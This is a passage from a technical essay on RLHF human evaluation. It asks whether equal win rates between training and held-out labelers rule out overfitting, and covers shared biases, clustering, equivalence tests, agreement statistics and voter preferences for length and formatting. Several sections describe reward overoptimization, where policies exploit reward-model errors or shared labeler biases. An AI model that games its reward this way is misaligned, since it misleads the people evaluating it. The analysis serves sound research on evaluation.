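Average accuracy can hide people whom a model predicts badly. Cai and colleagues report that for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM participants, even their personalized model was only 37.9% accurate, for seen and unseen participants alike. That is worse than guessing, but much of it could be bad luck rather than evidence of a neglected minority. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for every participant and was tested on ten comparisons per person, its measured accuracy for the unluckiest tenth would still average about 37%. With so few judgments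 per person, a low score could reflect either unusual tastes or chance.

None of these experiments left out an entire population. A random split gives both halves of PRISM roughly the same mix of countries, ages and political views, so it shows how well a reward model does on new people similar to those in its training data. Testing the model on a new kind of person would require leaving a whole group out of training, such as everyone from one region.

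### From predicting choices to pleasing people

A policy trained on a reward model's scores could please held-out labelers much less than training labelers, even if the reward model predicts held-out labelers' choices almost as well. The reward model's accuracy depends on how often a feature appears in the comparisons, and reinforcement learning can change how often that feature appears in the policy's responses.

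The InstructGPT test could miss a preference that only the training labelers hold if it concerns a rare habit. Suppose the supervised baseline ends one answer in 100 with a proverb. All else being equal, training labelers choose the answer with the proverb 73% of the time, and held-out labelers have no preference. Only about 2% of comparisons between two baseline answers will include exactly one answer with a proverb. In those comparisons, a reward model that favors the proverb is right 73% of the time for training labelers and 50% for held-out labelers. Over all comparisons, the gap in accuracy is less than half a point, which is within the test's ± 0.9 margin.

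If a policy is trained on this reward model with a β of 0.1, the ideal policy has about 22,000 times the original odds of showing the habit, as with the restated questions earlier, so more than 99% of its answers end with a proverb. If the answers are otherwise as good as before, training labelers prefer them to the baseline's about 73% of the time, and outsiders 50%. The half-point gap in prediction has become a 23-point gap in win rate. Actual training stops well short of the ideal policy, but InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, a weaker penalty that permits larger changes for the same reward.

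A person-by-person test also uses comparisons collected before the policy was trained. Most of InstructGPT's training comparisons showed outputs from supervised models, and the policy may later produce outputs that are rare or absent among them. The reward model's errors on such outputs don't affect its measured accuracy, but they can lead to overoptimization.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every score doesn't change which output is predicted to win, but it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Raj's correction for differences in how people use a rating scale, for example, multiplies the reward model's scores for each participant by a number, almost always positive, and adds a constant. Accuracy was 68.3% with and without the correction. Yet in a trial of reinforcement learning with another reward model, training with the uncorrected scores collapsed once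 the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, while training with the corrected scores did not.

Raj also cites *The reward model selection crisis in personalized alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which measured how reward models' accuracy relates to the accuracy of the resulting policies on a benchmark of personal preferences. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, was between 0.08 and 0.31. If there were no ties, the more accurate of two reward models would lead to the better policy only 54% to 66% of the time. The benchmark concerns personalized models, so the figures may not carry over to a pooled model such as InstructGPT's.

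Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments only predict choices and don't include training a policy or generating text. Bose and colleagues point out a practical obstacle: the people in a stored dataset are no longer available to judge new outputs. To find out whether people who didn't label the training data like what a policy writes, researchers have to recruit people to read it, as OpenAI did with its held-out labelers.

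## What agreement between the two groups rules out

When held-out labelers prefer a policy's outputs about as often as the training labelers do, the policy's success probably depends little on the training labelers' individual preferences. It may still depend a good deal on tastes both groups share.

### The parts of a labeler's score

Let a labeler's score for an output be the sum of four parts:

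score = q + b + u + noise

The output's true quality, by whatever standard the developers care about, is q. The shared bias b is a departure from true quality common to both groups of labelers, such as a liking for long answers. The individual preference u is specific to one labeler and averages to zero over many people. The noise covers slips and changes of mood, which vary even when the same labeler judges the same output twice. Each part averages zero over the supervised baseline's outputs, so a positive score means better than the baseline.

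If the reward model learns the training labelers' judgments perfectly, the noise averages out and the reward for an output is

reward = q + b + ū

where ū is the average of the training labelers' individual preferences. Reinforcement learning increases this sum, whichever of the three parts the increase comes from.

Both groups then grade the policy's outputs. On average the training labelers give q + b + ū and the held-out labelers give q + b + v̄, where v̄ is the average of their own individual preferences. Subtracting one from the other gives

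training grade − held-out grade = ū − v̄

Quality and shared bias cancel in the difference between the two groups, leaving only ū and v̄. Training had no access to the held-out labelers' preferences, so with enough of these labelers v̄ should be close to zero on the policy's outputs. Since ū averaged zero on the baseline's outputs, a positive value on the policy's outputs means that training has exploited the training labelers' individual preferences, which is overfitting to labelers.

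Bias that both groups share cancels out when their grades are compared, so equal grades don't show how much of the gain is quality. If both groups rate the policy 2 points above the baseline, it may have gained 2 points of quality, or half a point of quality with shared bias adding the other 1.5.

### Choosing the best of 100 outputs

Suppose, as an invented example, that output quality has a variance of 1, shared bias has a variance of 0.25, and each labeler's individual preference has a variance of 1. These components are independent and normally distributed. The policy writes 100 outputs for each prompt and submits the one with the highest reward. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean.

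With 40 equally weighted labelers, averaging cuts the variance of individual preference from 1 to 1/40, or 0.025. The reward then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.025 = 1.275 and a standard deviation of 1.129. The chosen output's reward is therefore on average 2.508 × 1.129 = 2.83 points above the mean.

According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), when a score is the sum of independent normal parts, each part contributes to such a gain in proportion to its variance. Quality therefore accounts for 1/1.275 of the gain, or 78%.

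| | 40 labelers | 3 labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of ū | 0.025 | 0.333 |
| Variance of the reward | 1.275 | 1.583 |
| Gain from quality | 2.22 (78%) | 1.99 (63%) |
| Gain from shared bias | 0.56 (20%) | 0.50 (16%) |
| Gain from individual preference | 0.06 (2%) | 0.66 (21%) |
| Training labelers' grade | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| Held-out labelers' grade | 2.78 | 2.49 |

Three training labelers grade their policy higher than 40 grade theirs, although the three-labeler policy produces worse outputs. Held-out labelers would correct this, since they grade that policy 0.66 points lower than its training labelers do. With 40 training labelers, the two groups' grades are almost equal, but both include 0.56 points of shared bias, ten times the contribution of individual preference.

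The difference looks smaller in win rates. If labelers make no mistakes when comparing the chosen output with a random one, then with three labelers the training group prefers the chosen output about 96% of the time and the held-out group 90%. With 40 labelers, the rates are 93.6% and 93.1%.

Choosing the best of 100 is simpler than reinforcement learning, but each part contributes the same share of the gain in both. With normal distributions, the ideal policy under the penalty raises the average of each part by its variance divided by β. Actual training usually gains less. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) trained a small language model on preferences from one reward model and graded it with another. The model gained about half of what the ideal policy would have gained at the same distance from the starting model.

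### When a few people supply most of the data

Labelers rarely do equal amounts of work. If labeler i supplies a share wᵢ of the data and has influence in proportion, the variance of ū is Σwᵢ² times that of one labeler's preference. The pool therefore averages out individual preferences only as well as an equally weighted pool of this size would:

effective number of labelers = 1 / Σwᵢ²

Forty people with equal shares of the data have an effective number of 40. If five of them supply half the data in equal parts and the other 35 split the rest evenly, the effective number is about 17.5. In the example, individual preference would then account for about 4% of the gain instead of 2%.

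Such concentration does occur. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, with data from 56 contractors. The top five supplied about half of the data, so the effective number of contractors was at most about 18, and below 10 if one of the five supplied 30% of the total. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, so the effective number was at most about 31, however many others took part. OpenBookQA had 84 writers, but one wrote nearly a quarter of it, so their effective number was at most about 15.

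The effective number of labelers can also differ from one feature to another. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeler judge most comparisons, so individual preferences average out only if the reward model combines what it learns from different people's comparisons. It probably learns about numbered lists from nearly every labeler. But less than 4% of the InstructGPT data was in languages other than English, and for some of those languages the model may have learned from only two or three people. On those prompts, a pool of 40 might average out individual preferences no better than the pool of three.

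The formula also assumes that labelers' individual preferences are uncorrelated. If every pair of labelers has a correlation of c, the variance of ū for n equally weighted labelers is c + (1 − c)/n, which never falls below c. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 labelers average out their preferences no better than four or five independent people would, and ū accounts for 15% of the gain.

Stressful working conditions are one possible source of correlation. They might push many labelers' judgments in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove such a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this as a hypothesis to test in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. A held-out comparison would detect the shift only if the held-out labelers worked under better conditions. If both groups were equally stressed, the shift would be part of b and would cancel.

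### How much depends on the assumptions

The subtraction requires fewer assumptions than the percentages do. If both groups apply the same standard and have the same shared bias, quality and shared bias cancel out, whatever their distributions and whether or not they are related. The percentages depend on independence, normality and perfect reward learning.

Without independence, selecting for one part of the score also changes the others. If longer answers tend to be better, for example, selecting for length brings some quality with it. Choi and colleagues give a formula that allows for this. For a policy close to the baseline,

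gain in a target ≈ √(2K) × covariance(target, reward) / standard deviation(reward)

The target can be true quality or the held-out labelers' grade. K, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the baseline. It is the average of log(π/ρ), the quantity in the penalty, over the policy's outputs.

They tested the formula, with a correction for curvature, on existing human ratings. They used one labeler's scores as the reward and the average of the other labelers' scores as the target, which is much like having a training pool of one and a small held-out group. For summaries, reweighting the outputs toward higher rewards raised the target by 0.215 on average, and the formula's predictions were off by 0.017. Predictions that assumed the one labeler's errors were unrelated to the target were off by 0.088. For machine translations, predictions that made this assumption were off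 by 0.62, when the average gain was 0.85. Some of this error would arise even with independent labelers, because the target contains the other labelers' individual preferences. Still, the 2% in the example shouldn't be used as an estimate for a real pool.

If the parts of the score are normally distributed, each part's share stays the same whether the policy chooses from 100 outputs or 10,000. If one part occasionally takes extreme values, the policy picks those outputs more often as it chooses from more of them, and that part's share grows.

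A real reward model also makes errors. Suppose these add a variance of 0.5 to the reward in the case of 40 labelers. The reward model then gives the chosen output 3.34 points, but the training labelers give it 2.40 and the held-out labelers 2.35. The output's quality falls from 2.22 to 1.88 because the policy partly selects for errors. The difference between the groups is as small as before, since no labeler in either group shares the reward model's errors.

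### Overfitting and overoptimization

A high reward can therefore be misleading in three ways, and the two groups of labelers react differently to them.

| What the policy exploits | Reward model's score | Training labelers | Held-out labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the reward model that no person shares | high | dislike the output | dislike the output |
| Training labelers' individual preferences (overfitting to labelers) | high | like the output | see no improvement |
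| Shared bias | high | like the output | like the output |

If training labelers and held-out labelers agree on a model's quality, that rules out overfitting to the training labelers' preferences. It doesn't rule out reward-model errors or biases that both groups share, because neither makes the groups disagree. Developers can find reward-model errors by showing the outputs to either group, but a shared bias won't show up when they ask either group which output it prefers.

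In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies his textbook, Lambert draws a related distinction between overfitting and overoptimization. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy improves its reward, even on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what users want. Overfitting to labelers resembles ordinary overfitting, except that the gain fails to carry over to new people rather than to new prompts.

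In OpenAI's earlier work on summarization, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found reward-model errors without a held-out group of labelers. They trained a series of policies against one reward model with weaker and weaker penalties, and had labelers compare the results with summaries written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, which became overoptimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences.

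Gao and colleagues measured the effect without human labelers. InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters, played the part of the humans and labeled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from most of these labels, and policies then optimized the smaller models' scores. For choosing the best of n outputs, the score from the large model followed

α√K − γK

where α and γ depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises until √K reaches α/2γ and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of similar shape. The decline can't be overfitting to labelers, because a single model supplied all the labels and also graded the results. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the smaller models had learned from. They also point out that their experiments leave out any mismatch between the labels and what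 people really want, which is where shared bias would come in.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found further evidence that these errors come from the reward model. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and gave each output the lowest of the five scores. When choosing the best of up to 12,500 outputs, this eliminated overoptimization, even when they reversed a quarter of the labels. Since all five models learned from the same labels, errors on which they differed came from the training process. Taking the lowest score can't remove an individual preference or a shared bias that all five have learned.

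Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used a different check. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then optimized a policy against one model and scored it with the other. They report significant failures once optimization pushed scores much higher. As far as they report, they did not also split the crowdworkers between the halves. If the same crowdworkers contributed to both, both reward models learned the same individual preferences, and the check could not detect overfitting to those crowdworkers.

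The newest follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), examines how the best achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, which were used to train smaller reward models. The highest score that policies reached before overoptimization set in grew roughly with √(log M), although log M fit about as well for the smallest reward model. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimizing a reward model is much like using noisy comparisons to choose among independent draws from a normal distribution, which supports using the best-of-100 example.

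However, M is the number of comparisons, not the number of labelers. A million more comparisons from the same three labelers would reduce the reward model's errors but not ū. To shrink ū, developers need more labelers or a more even division of the work, neither of which affects b.

### Whether the InstructGPT inference holds

The subtraction supports the conclusion of Ouyang and colleagues that their models were not simply overfitting to the training labelers. If the two groups' win rates were about the same, training added little that only the training labelers liked, at least on average over customers' prompts. This conclusion doesn't require normal distributions or a perfect reward model, but it does depend on how close the rates were, because win rates compress differences. For example, in the pool of three, individual preference accounted for a fifth of the gain but moved the win rate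 by only six points.

Ouyang and colleagues claim no more than this. Agreement between the two groups is not evidence that labelers in general judge quality correctly, because equal win rates are just as likely if a bias shared by both groups supplied 20% of the gain as if it supplied none.

A pool of 40 also made overfitting to labelers unlikely. Suppose one labeler in 40 chooses outputs with a certain feature 99% of the time, all else being equal, and the others don't care about it. The pool then chooses outputs with the feature 51.2% of the time. Even if every policy output had the feature and no baseline output did, the feature would add only 1.2 points to the training labelers' win rate. In a pool of three, the same labeler would add 16 points. So even before hiring any held-out labelers, the researchers could expect the two groups to agree, as long as the 40 had reasonably independent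 tastes and shared the work fairly evenly.

There was more reason to doubt that the training labelers' tastes were independent, because OpenAI's screening and guidance could have given them a shared taste that outsiders lacked. If this had produced a correlation of 0.2 among the training labelers only, the win rates in the example would be about 95% from them and 91% from the held-out group. The reported agreement is therefore evidence against a strong shared taste of this kind, unless the held-out labelers received the same guidance. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the experiment could have detected a four-point gap.

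## How many labelers the comparison needs

A four-point gap between the two groups' win rates could come from overfitting to the training labelers or from luck in which held-out labelers the developers hired. More comparisons from the same people reduce only part of that luck. If one held-out labeler compares 2,000 pairs of outputs and prefers the policy's output in 70% of them, we know that person's taste quite precisely but still know little about anyone else's.

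### Why extra comparisons stop helping

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in judgments that comes from differences between labelers:

ρ = variance between labelers / (variance between labelers + variance within labelers)

If ρ is 0, it makes no difference who judges a pair. If ρ is 1, each labeler always picks the same model, and a second comparison by the same person adds nothing. In between, when each labeler makes m comparisons, every judgment correlates with m − 1 others by the same person, and each of those adds ρ to the variance of the group's win rate. The variance therefore grows by a factor called the design effect:

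design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

As an invented example, let two groups make 2,000 comparisons each, with a true win rate of 70% and a ρ of 0.02. That ρ looks tiny, but it means that labelers' own long-run win rates have a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 6.5 points. About two-thirds of labelers would prefer the policy between 63.5% and 76.5% of the time. The 95% interval on the difference between the groups is then

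±1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × design effect / 2,000)

| Labelers per group | Comparisons each | Design effect | Worth this many independent comparisons | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 4.98 | 402 | ±6.3 points |
| 40 | 50 | 1.98 | 1,010 | ±4.0 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | ±2.8 points |

An analyst who ignores the clustering of judgments by labeler will report ±2.8 points for every row. (A single group's win rate would have an interval of ±2.0.) Even the ±6.3 interval is slightly too narrow, because with so few labelers the multiplier should be about 2.1 instead of 1.96.

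If the true gap is four points, a comparison with ten labelers per group has about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant difference, and one with forty per group has about a one-in-two chance. An 80% chance requires about 80 labelers per group making 50 comparisons each, or about 50 making 200 each, though the second plan takes more than twice as many comparisons in total. Without knowing the number of held-out labelers, nobody can calculate how large a gap the InstructGPT experiment could have detected.

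A fixed number of people also limits precision. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) derives this limit for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. One planned trial had 20 midwifery teams in each arm and was meant to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%. With ρ at 0.005, 22 women per team would give an 80% chance of detecting it. With ρ at 0.07, no number of women would be enough, and the smallest rise the trial could reliably detect would be about 12 points. In the labeler example, ten people per group can't bring the interval below ±5.7 points, however many comparisons they make.

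If all the training labelers take part in the evaluation, they are the entire group whose preferences the policy could have overfitted, so there is no sampling error from choosing among them. The width of the interval then depends most on the number of held-out labelers. With forty training labelers, the interval shrinks to ±4.9 points for ten held-out labelers and ±3.5 for forty.

These figures assume that labelers do equal shares of the work. If five of the forty labelers in each group do half the comparisons, the interval for two sampled groups widens from ±4.0 to ±5.1 points. The figures also depend heavily on ρ, which Hemming and colleagues put between 0 and 0.1 for most medical studies. At 0.1, the intervals would be ±13 points for ten labelers and ±6.9 for forty. Developers can estimate ρ from the spread of their labelers' individual win rates. If each labeler does 200 comparisons,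 the standard deviation of those rates would be 3.2 points from chance alone and 7.2 points with a ρ of 0.02.

In real evaluations, too, results can depend heavily on a few labelers. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three labelers rated emojis that language models had produced for 290 sentences. Differences between labelers accounted for 22.1% of the variation in ratings, and differences between models for 0.7%. Leaving out one labeler moved Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first, and leaving out another moved it to last. A reliable ranking would have required 27 labelers. Win rates probably need fewer labelers, because someone who rates generously does so for both outputs in a comparison.

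*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models by resampling existing human ratings. In one dataset, people had rated social media comments for toxicity in batches of 20. The simulation needed 500 ratings to tell the models apart by accuracy when it ignored that the same people had rated a whole batch, and 2,500 when it took this into account.

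### Testing for equivalence

Suppose the developers run the study with ten labelers per group, and the policy wins 75% of comparisons among training labelers and 70% among held-out labelers. The difference is not statistically significant, but the study is too small to show that the groups agree. A real five-point drop would be a fifth of the policy's lead among training labelers, which is 25 points over an even split.

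Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. They recommend equivalence testing, which requires researchers to choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. The researchers then test the hypothesis that the true difference exceeds the margin in one direction, and the hypothesis that it does so in the other. If they reject both at the 5% level, they can call the groups equivalent within that margin. In practice, they check whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

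With a margin of five points and an observed difference of one point, the example gives these results:

| Analysis | 90% interval on the difference | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 labelers per group | −2.4 to 4.4 | yes |
| 10 labelers per group | −4.3 to 6.3 | no |
| 10 per group, clustering ignored | −1.4 to 3.4 | yes, wrongly |

With ten labelers per group, the interval extends 5.3 points in each direction, so the comparison could not show equivalence within five points even if the two win rates were identical. The developers can know this before hiring anyone.

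Developers have to choose the margin before they see the result, because afterward they could choose one that the result meets. Lakens (2017) gives the same advice in *Equivalence Tests*. Drug regulators use a fixed margin: according to Tomek and colleagues, a drug counts as bioequivalent to a reference drug if the 90% interval for the ratio between them falls within 0.80 to 1.25. RLHF has no such convention, but developers could base a margin on the size of the gain they claim or on the kind of overfitting they want to exclude. The shared taste among training labelers considered earlier would produce a four-point gap, so to exclude that gap the margin would have to be four points or less. A comparison with forty labelers per group would then pass only if the observed difference were under about 0.7 points.

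Overfitting should make the training labelers' win rate higher than the held-out labelers', so the upper end of the interval matters most. The InstructGPT paper reports "about the same rate" for both groups but gives no interval or margin, so the result describes the labelers sampled, not new labelers in general.

### Equal win rates, different choices

Two groups can have equal win rates and still choose different outputs, as the earlier example of 100 pairs showed. If both groups judge the same items and each prefers the policy on 70% of them, but their choices are independent, they agree on only 58% of the items (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

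Raw agreement, the share of items on which two labelers make the same choice, is easy to understand but hard to judge by itself. At a win rate of 90%, unrelated choices would match 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means labelers agree no more than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they agree perfectly. At a 70% win rate, chance agreement is 58%, so an observed agreement of 79% gives a κ of (0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

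Researchers usually compute kappa within one group. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extended it to pairs of labelers from different groups who judged the same items, and called the result cross-kappa, κₓ. This can be low because the groups have different standards or because the task is so ambiguous that nobody agrees with anybody. To separate these causes, they divide it by the geometric mean of the two within-group values:

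normalized κₓ = κₓ / √(κ of group 1 × κ of group 2)

In all three cases below, both groups have a 70% win rate and a within-group agreement of 79%.

| Agreement across groups | κₓ | Normalized κₓ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 0.50 | 1.0 | the groups are interchangeable |
| 68.5% | 0.25 | 0.5 | they share part of a standard |
| 58% | 0 | 0 | their standards are unrelated |

Ouyang and colleagues reported win rates and within-group agreement. A report that gave only these figures would look the same in every case.

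Wong and colleagues found examples close to both extremes in four million judgments of facial expressions in videos. Labelers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur saw the same videos under the same setup. For sadness, κ was 0.51 within Mexico City and 0.52 within Budapest, and κₓ between the cities was 0.47. For contentment, κ was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but κₓ was −0.03, so labelers were fairly consistent within each city while agreement between the cities was about chance level. The results for awe show why the normalization is useful. κₓ between Mexico City and Budapest was only 0.08, but agreement within each city was just 0.12, so the normalized value was fairly high, at 0.69.

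The study also shows a limit of the design effect. For contemplation, κ was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. An error bar calculated from either city's labelers would not indicate the other city's result, because it describes variation among people from the same pool. Forty held-out labelers from one city are a sample of that city, even if the interval around their win rate is narrow.

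### What high agreement leaves open

Agreement can rise because labelers adopt the same arbitrary rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, had six pairs of researchers separately write guidelines for rating chatbot responses, starting from the same short definitions of appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two of the pairs rated the same 50 responses repeatedly, discussing their disagreements between rounds, until their average κ reached 0.7, which many researchers consider sufficient.

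Both pairs achieved reliability, meaning that the two people in each pair gave similar ratings, but each pair agreed less with the other pair than within itself. One pair had decided to judge information content by how specific a response was, and the other by its length and correctness. Reliability does not establish validity, which requires that the ratings capture what the researchers intended to measure. If the two rules gave very different ratings, at least one of them must have been a poor measure of information. Reliability does not establish reproducibility either, since another team starting from the same definitions could arrive at different rules.

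The differences carried over to crowdworkers who followed the guidelines, even though Lee and colleagues had selected workers for agreeing with the researchers on a pilot task. On humanlikeness, κ was 0.19 among workers using the first pair's guidelines and 0.30 among those using the second's, but 0.09 between the two sets of workers. Agreement on appropriateness fell less between the sets, with κ at 0.37 and 0.58 within them and 0.37 between them, probably because people already share an idea of what makes a reply appropriate. The study was small, with two researchers per team, all of them coauthors. Still, the process resembles how developers refine instructions with a team of labelers, so high agreement within such a team could partly reflect how well its members learned the team's own conventions.

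Low agreement can also reflect differences in taste, which aren't a fault to remove. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair of outputs. Labelers preferred different outputs in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In samples of these pairs, the researchers most often traced the disagreement to length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases. Errors in the outputs played a part in only 14% and 24%, so most of the disagreement was about taste.

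The scores from ordinary reward models hardly reflect such splits. One model that predicted helpfulness on a five-point scale separated the two outputs by an average of 1.57 points when labelers agreed and 1.34 when they were strongly divided. Training on every labeler's choice instead of the majority's did not solve the problem. When Zhang and colleagues used a small difference in reward to identify divided pairs, it did slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a range of possible scores for each output did better, with no loss of accuracy in predicting choices.

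Training and held-out labelers may prefer a policy at the same rate even if it gives a minority in both groups answers they like less. Suppose 60% of people in each group prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones. Even a perfectly calibrated reward model would score long answers log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. With a KL coefficient β of 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of a long answer by about 58, so if the baseline wrote long answers half the time, the policy would write them 98% of the time. Both groups would then prefer the policy to the baseline at the same rate, but 40% of each group would usually get answers they liked less.

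### What a report would need to publish

Developers could make the claim checkable with a short set of figures:

- the number of people in each group, and how many comparisons each person made
- the number of prompts, and how many of the same output pairs both groups judged
- each group's win rate as a number, with the rule for counting ties
- the difference between the win rates, with an interval that treats labelers as clusters, and the estimate of ρ behind it
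- the equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers set it before collecting the judgments
- raw and chance-corrected agreement, both within each group and across the two

Some of this reporting is routine in other fields. The CONSORT guidelines for clustered medical trials require trials to report the number of clusters, their size and the intraclass correlation, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. For AI benchmarks, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions. Each cluster there is a group of questions about the same passage, and accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test.

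Human evaluations of language models rarely meet this standard, so InstructGPT's omissions are typical of the field. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers that used people to judge long generated texts. Only about half included the judges' guidelines or justified the choice of qualities to judge, and very few calculated the sample size they needed. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit covering 2,667 labeling tasks, found that papers often omitted labelers' training and the values of agreement statistics, especially when the task was to evaluate a model.

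A single file with one row per judgment would supply nearly all the statistics on the list. Each row would give the labeler's anonymous code and group, the prompt, the two outputs and the choice. Nobody can calculate ρ without the labeler codes, but Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often leave them out.

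## Preferences that labelers in both groups share: length, confidence and flattery

Comparing the two groups of labelers can't reveal a preference they share, however many labelers take part, so researchers have to find such preferences by other means. One sign is that unrelated groups, recruited by different organizations for different purposes, keep favoring the same thing. There is evidence that such groups favor long answers, confident wording and flattery, although it is harder to show that they are wrong to do so.

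### Length and formatting

OpenAI measured the effect of length two years before InstructGPT, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. The judges belonged to the same team as the labelers whose comparisons had trained the models. The trained models had learned to write longer summaries. To estimate how much of their success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths. Setting the lengths equal in the regression gives an estimate of the win rate without any advantage from length.

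By this estimate, the largest model's win rate against summaries by the original Reddit posters falls by about 5 points, to about 65%. Length also accounts for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size. The researchers had already limited the effect by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). Length could matter more where output length is unrestricted.

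Labelers preferred longer summaries only slightly, choosing the longer one about 57% of the time when the same supervised model had written both. A preference this small is hard to notice in one labeler's choices, but reinforcement learning can exploit it on every prompt.

Public comparison sites show whether other people share the preference. A visitor enters a prompt, reads two anonymous answers and votes for one, and the site ranks the models by their votes. The group behind one such site, Chatbot Arena, introduced an adjustment for style in August 2024, which LMSYS (2024) announced as a tool for separating style from substance. The method, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

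P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s is a model's score, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters give that difference. For length, z is based on the difference between the answers' token counts divided by their combined total. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520.

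Length had by far the largest weight, ahead of headers, bold text and lists. After the ranking was adjusted for these features, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) measures how length affected the choices of people using the company's chat application, who compared two answers during their own conversations and could declare a tie. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Because 95% of the comparisons came from people who made fewer than 20 each, a few heavy users can't have produced these results.

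Formatting also matters in the newest data, though its weight varies by site. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small comparison of ten models with 795 votes, found larger weights for list items (0.29) and bold text (0.22) than for length (0.17), and none for headers. On the French site compar:IA, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 54.6%. The increase in odds fell to 11.0% when the analysis also accounted for length and language, since the same answers often have several of these features.

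None of these voters worked on a developer's labeling team, but not all of them are strictly held-out. Li and colleagues released voting data publicly, so any developer could train on it. Scale AI promises not to share the votes behind its ranking with outsiders, so its users come closer to being held-out labelers. OpenAI's contractors, Arena's visitors and Scale AI's users on six continents all tended to favor longer answers. A quirk of one labeling team would not recur across all three groups, so a newly hired group of held-out labelers would very probably share the preference.

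### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice in it. Five language models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. The researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or authoritative, as if they knew it well. Other instructions varied how complex the language was.

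The judges were native English speakers recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, not from the teams that had trained the models. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The hidden instructions could have changed the number of real errors, so the researchers also checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves.

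The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. This gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers in the models' normal tone, but the crowdworkers reported more. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. They left refusals out of these comparisons because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

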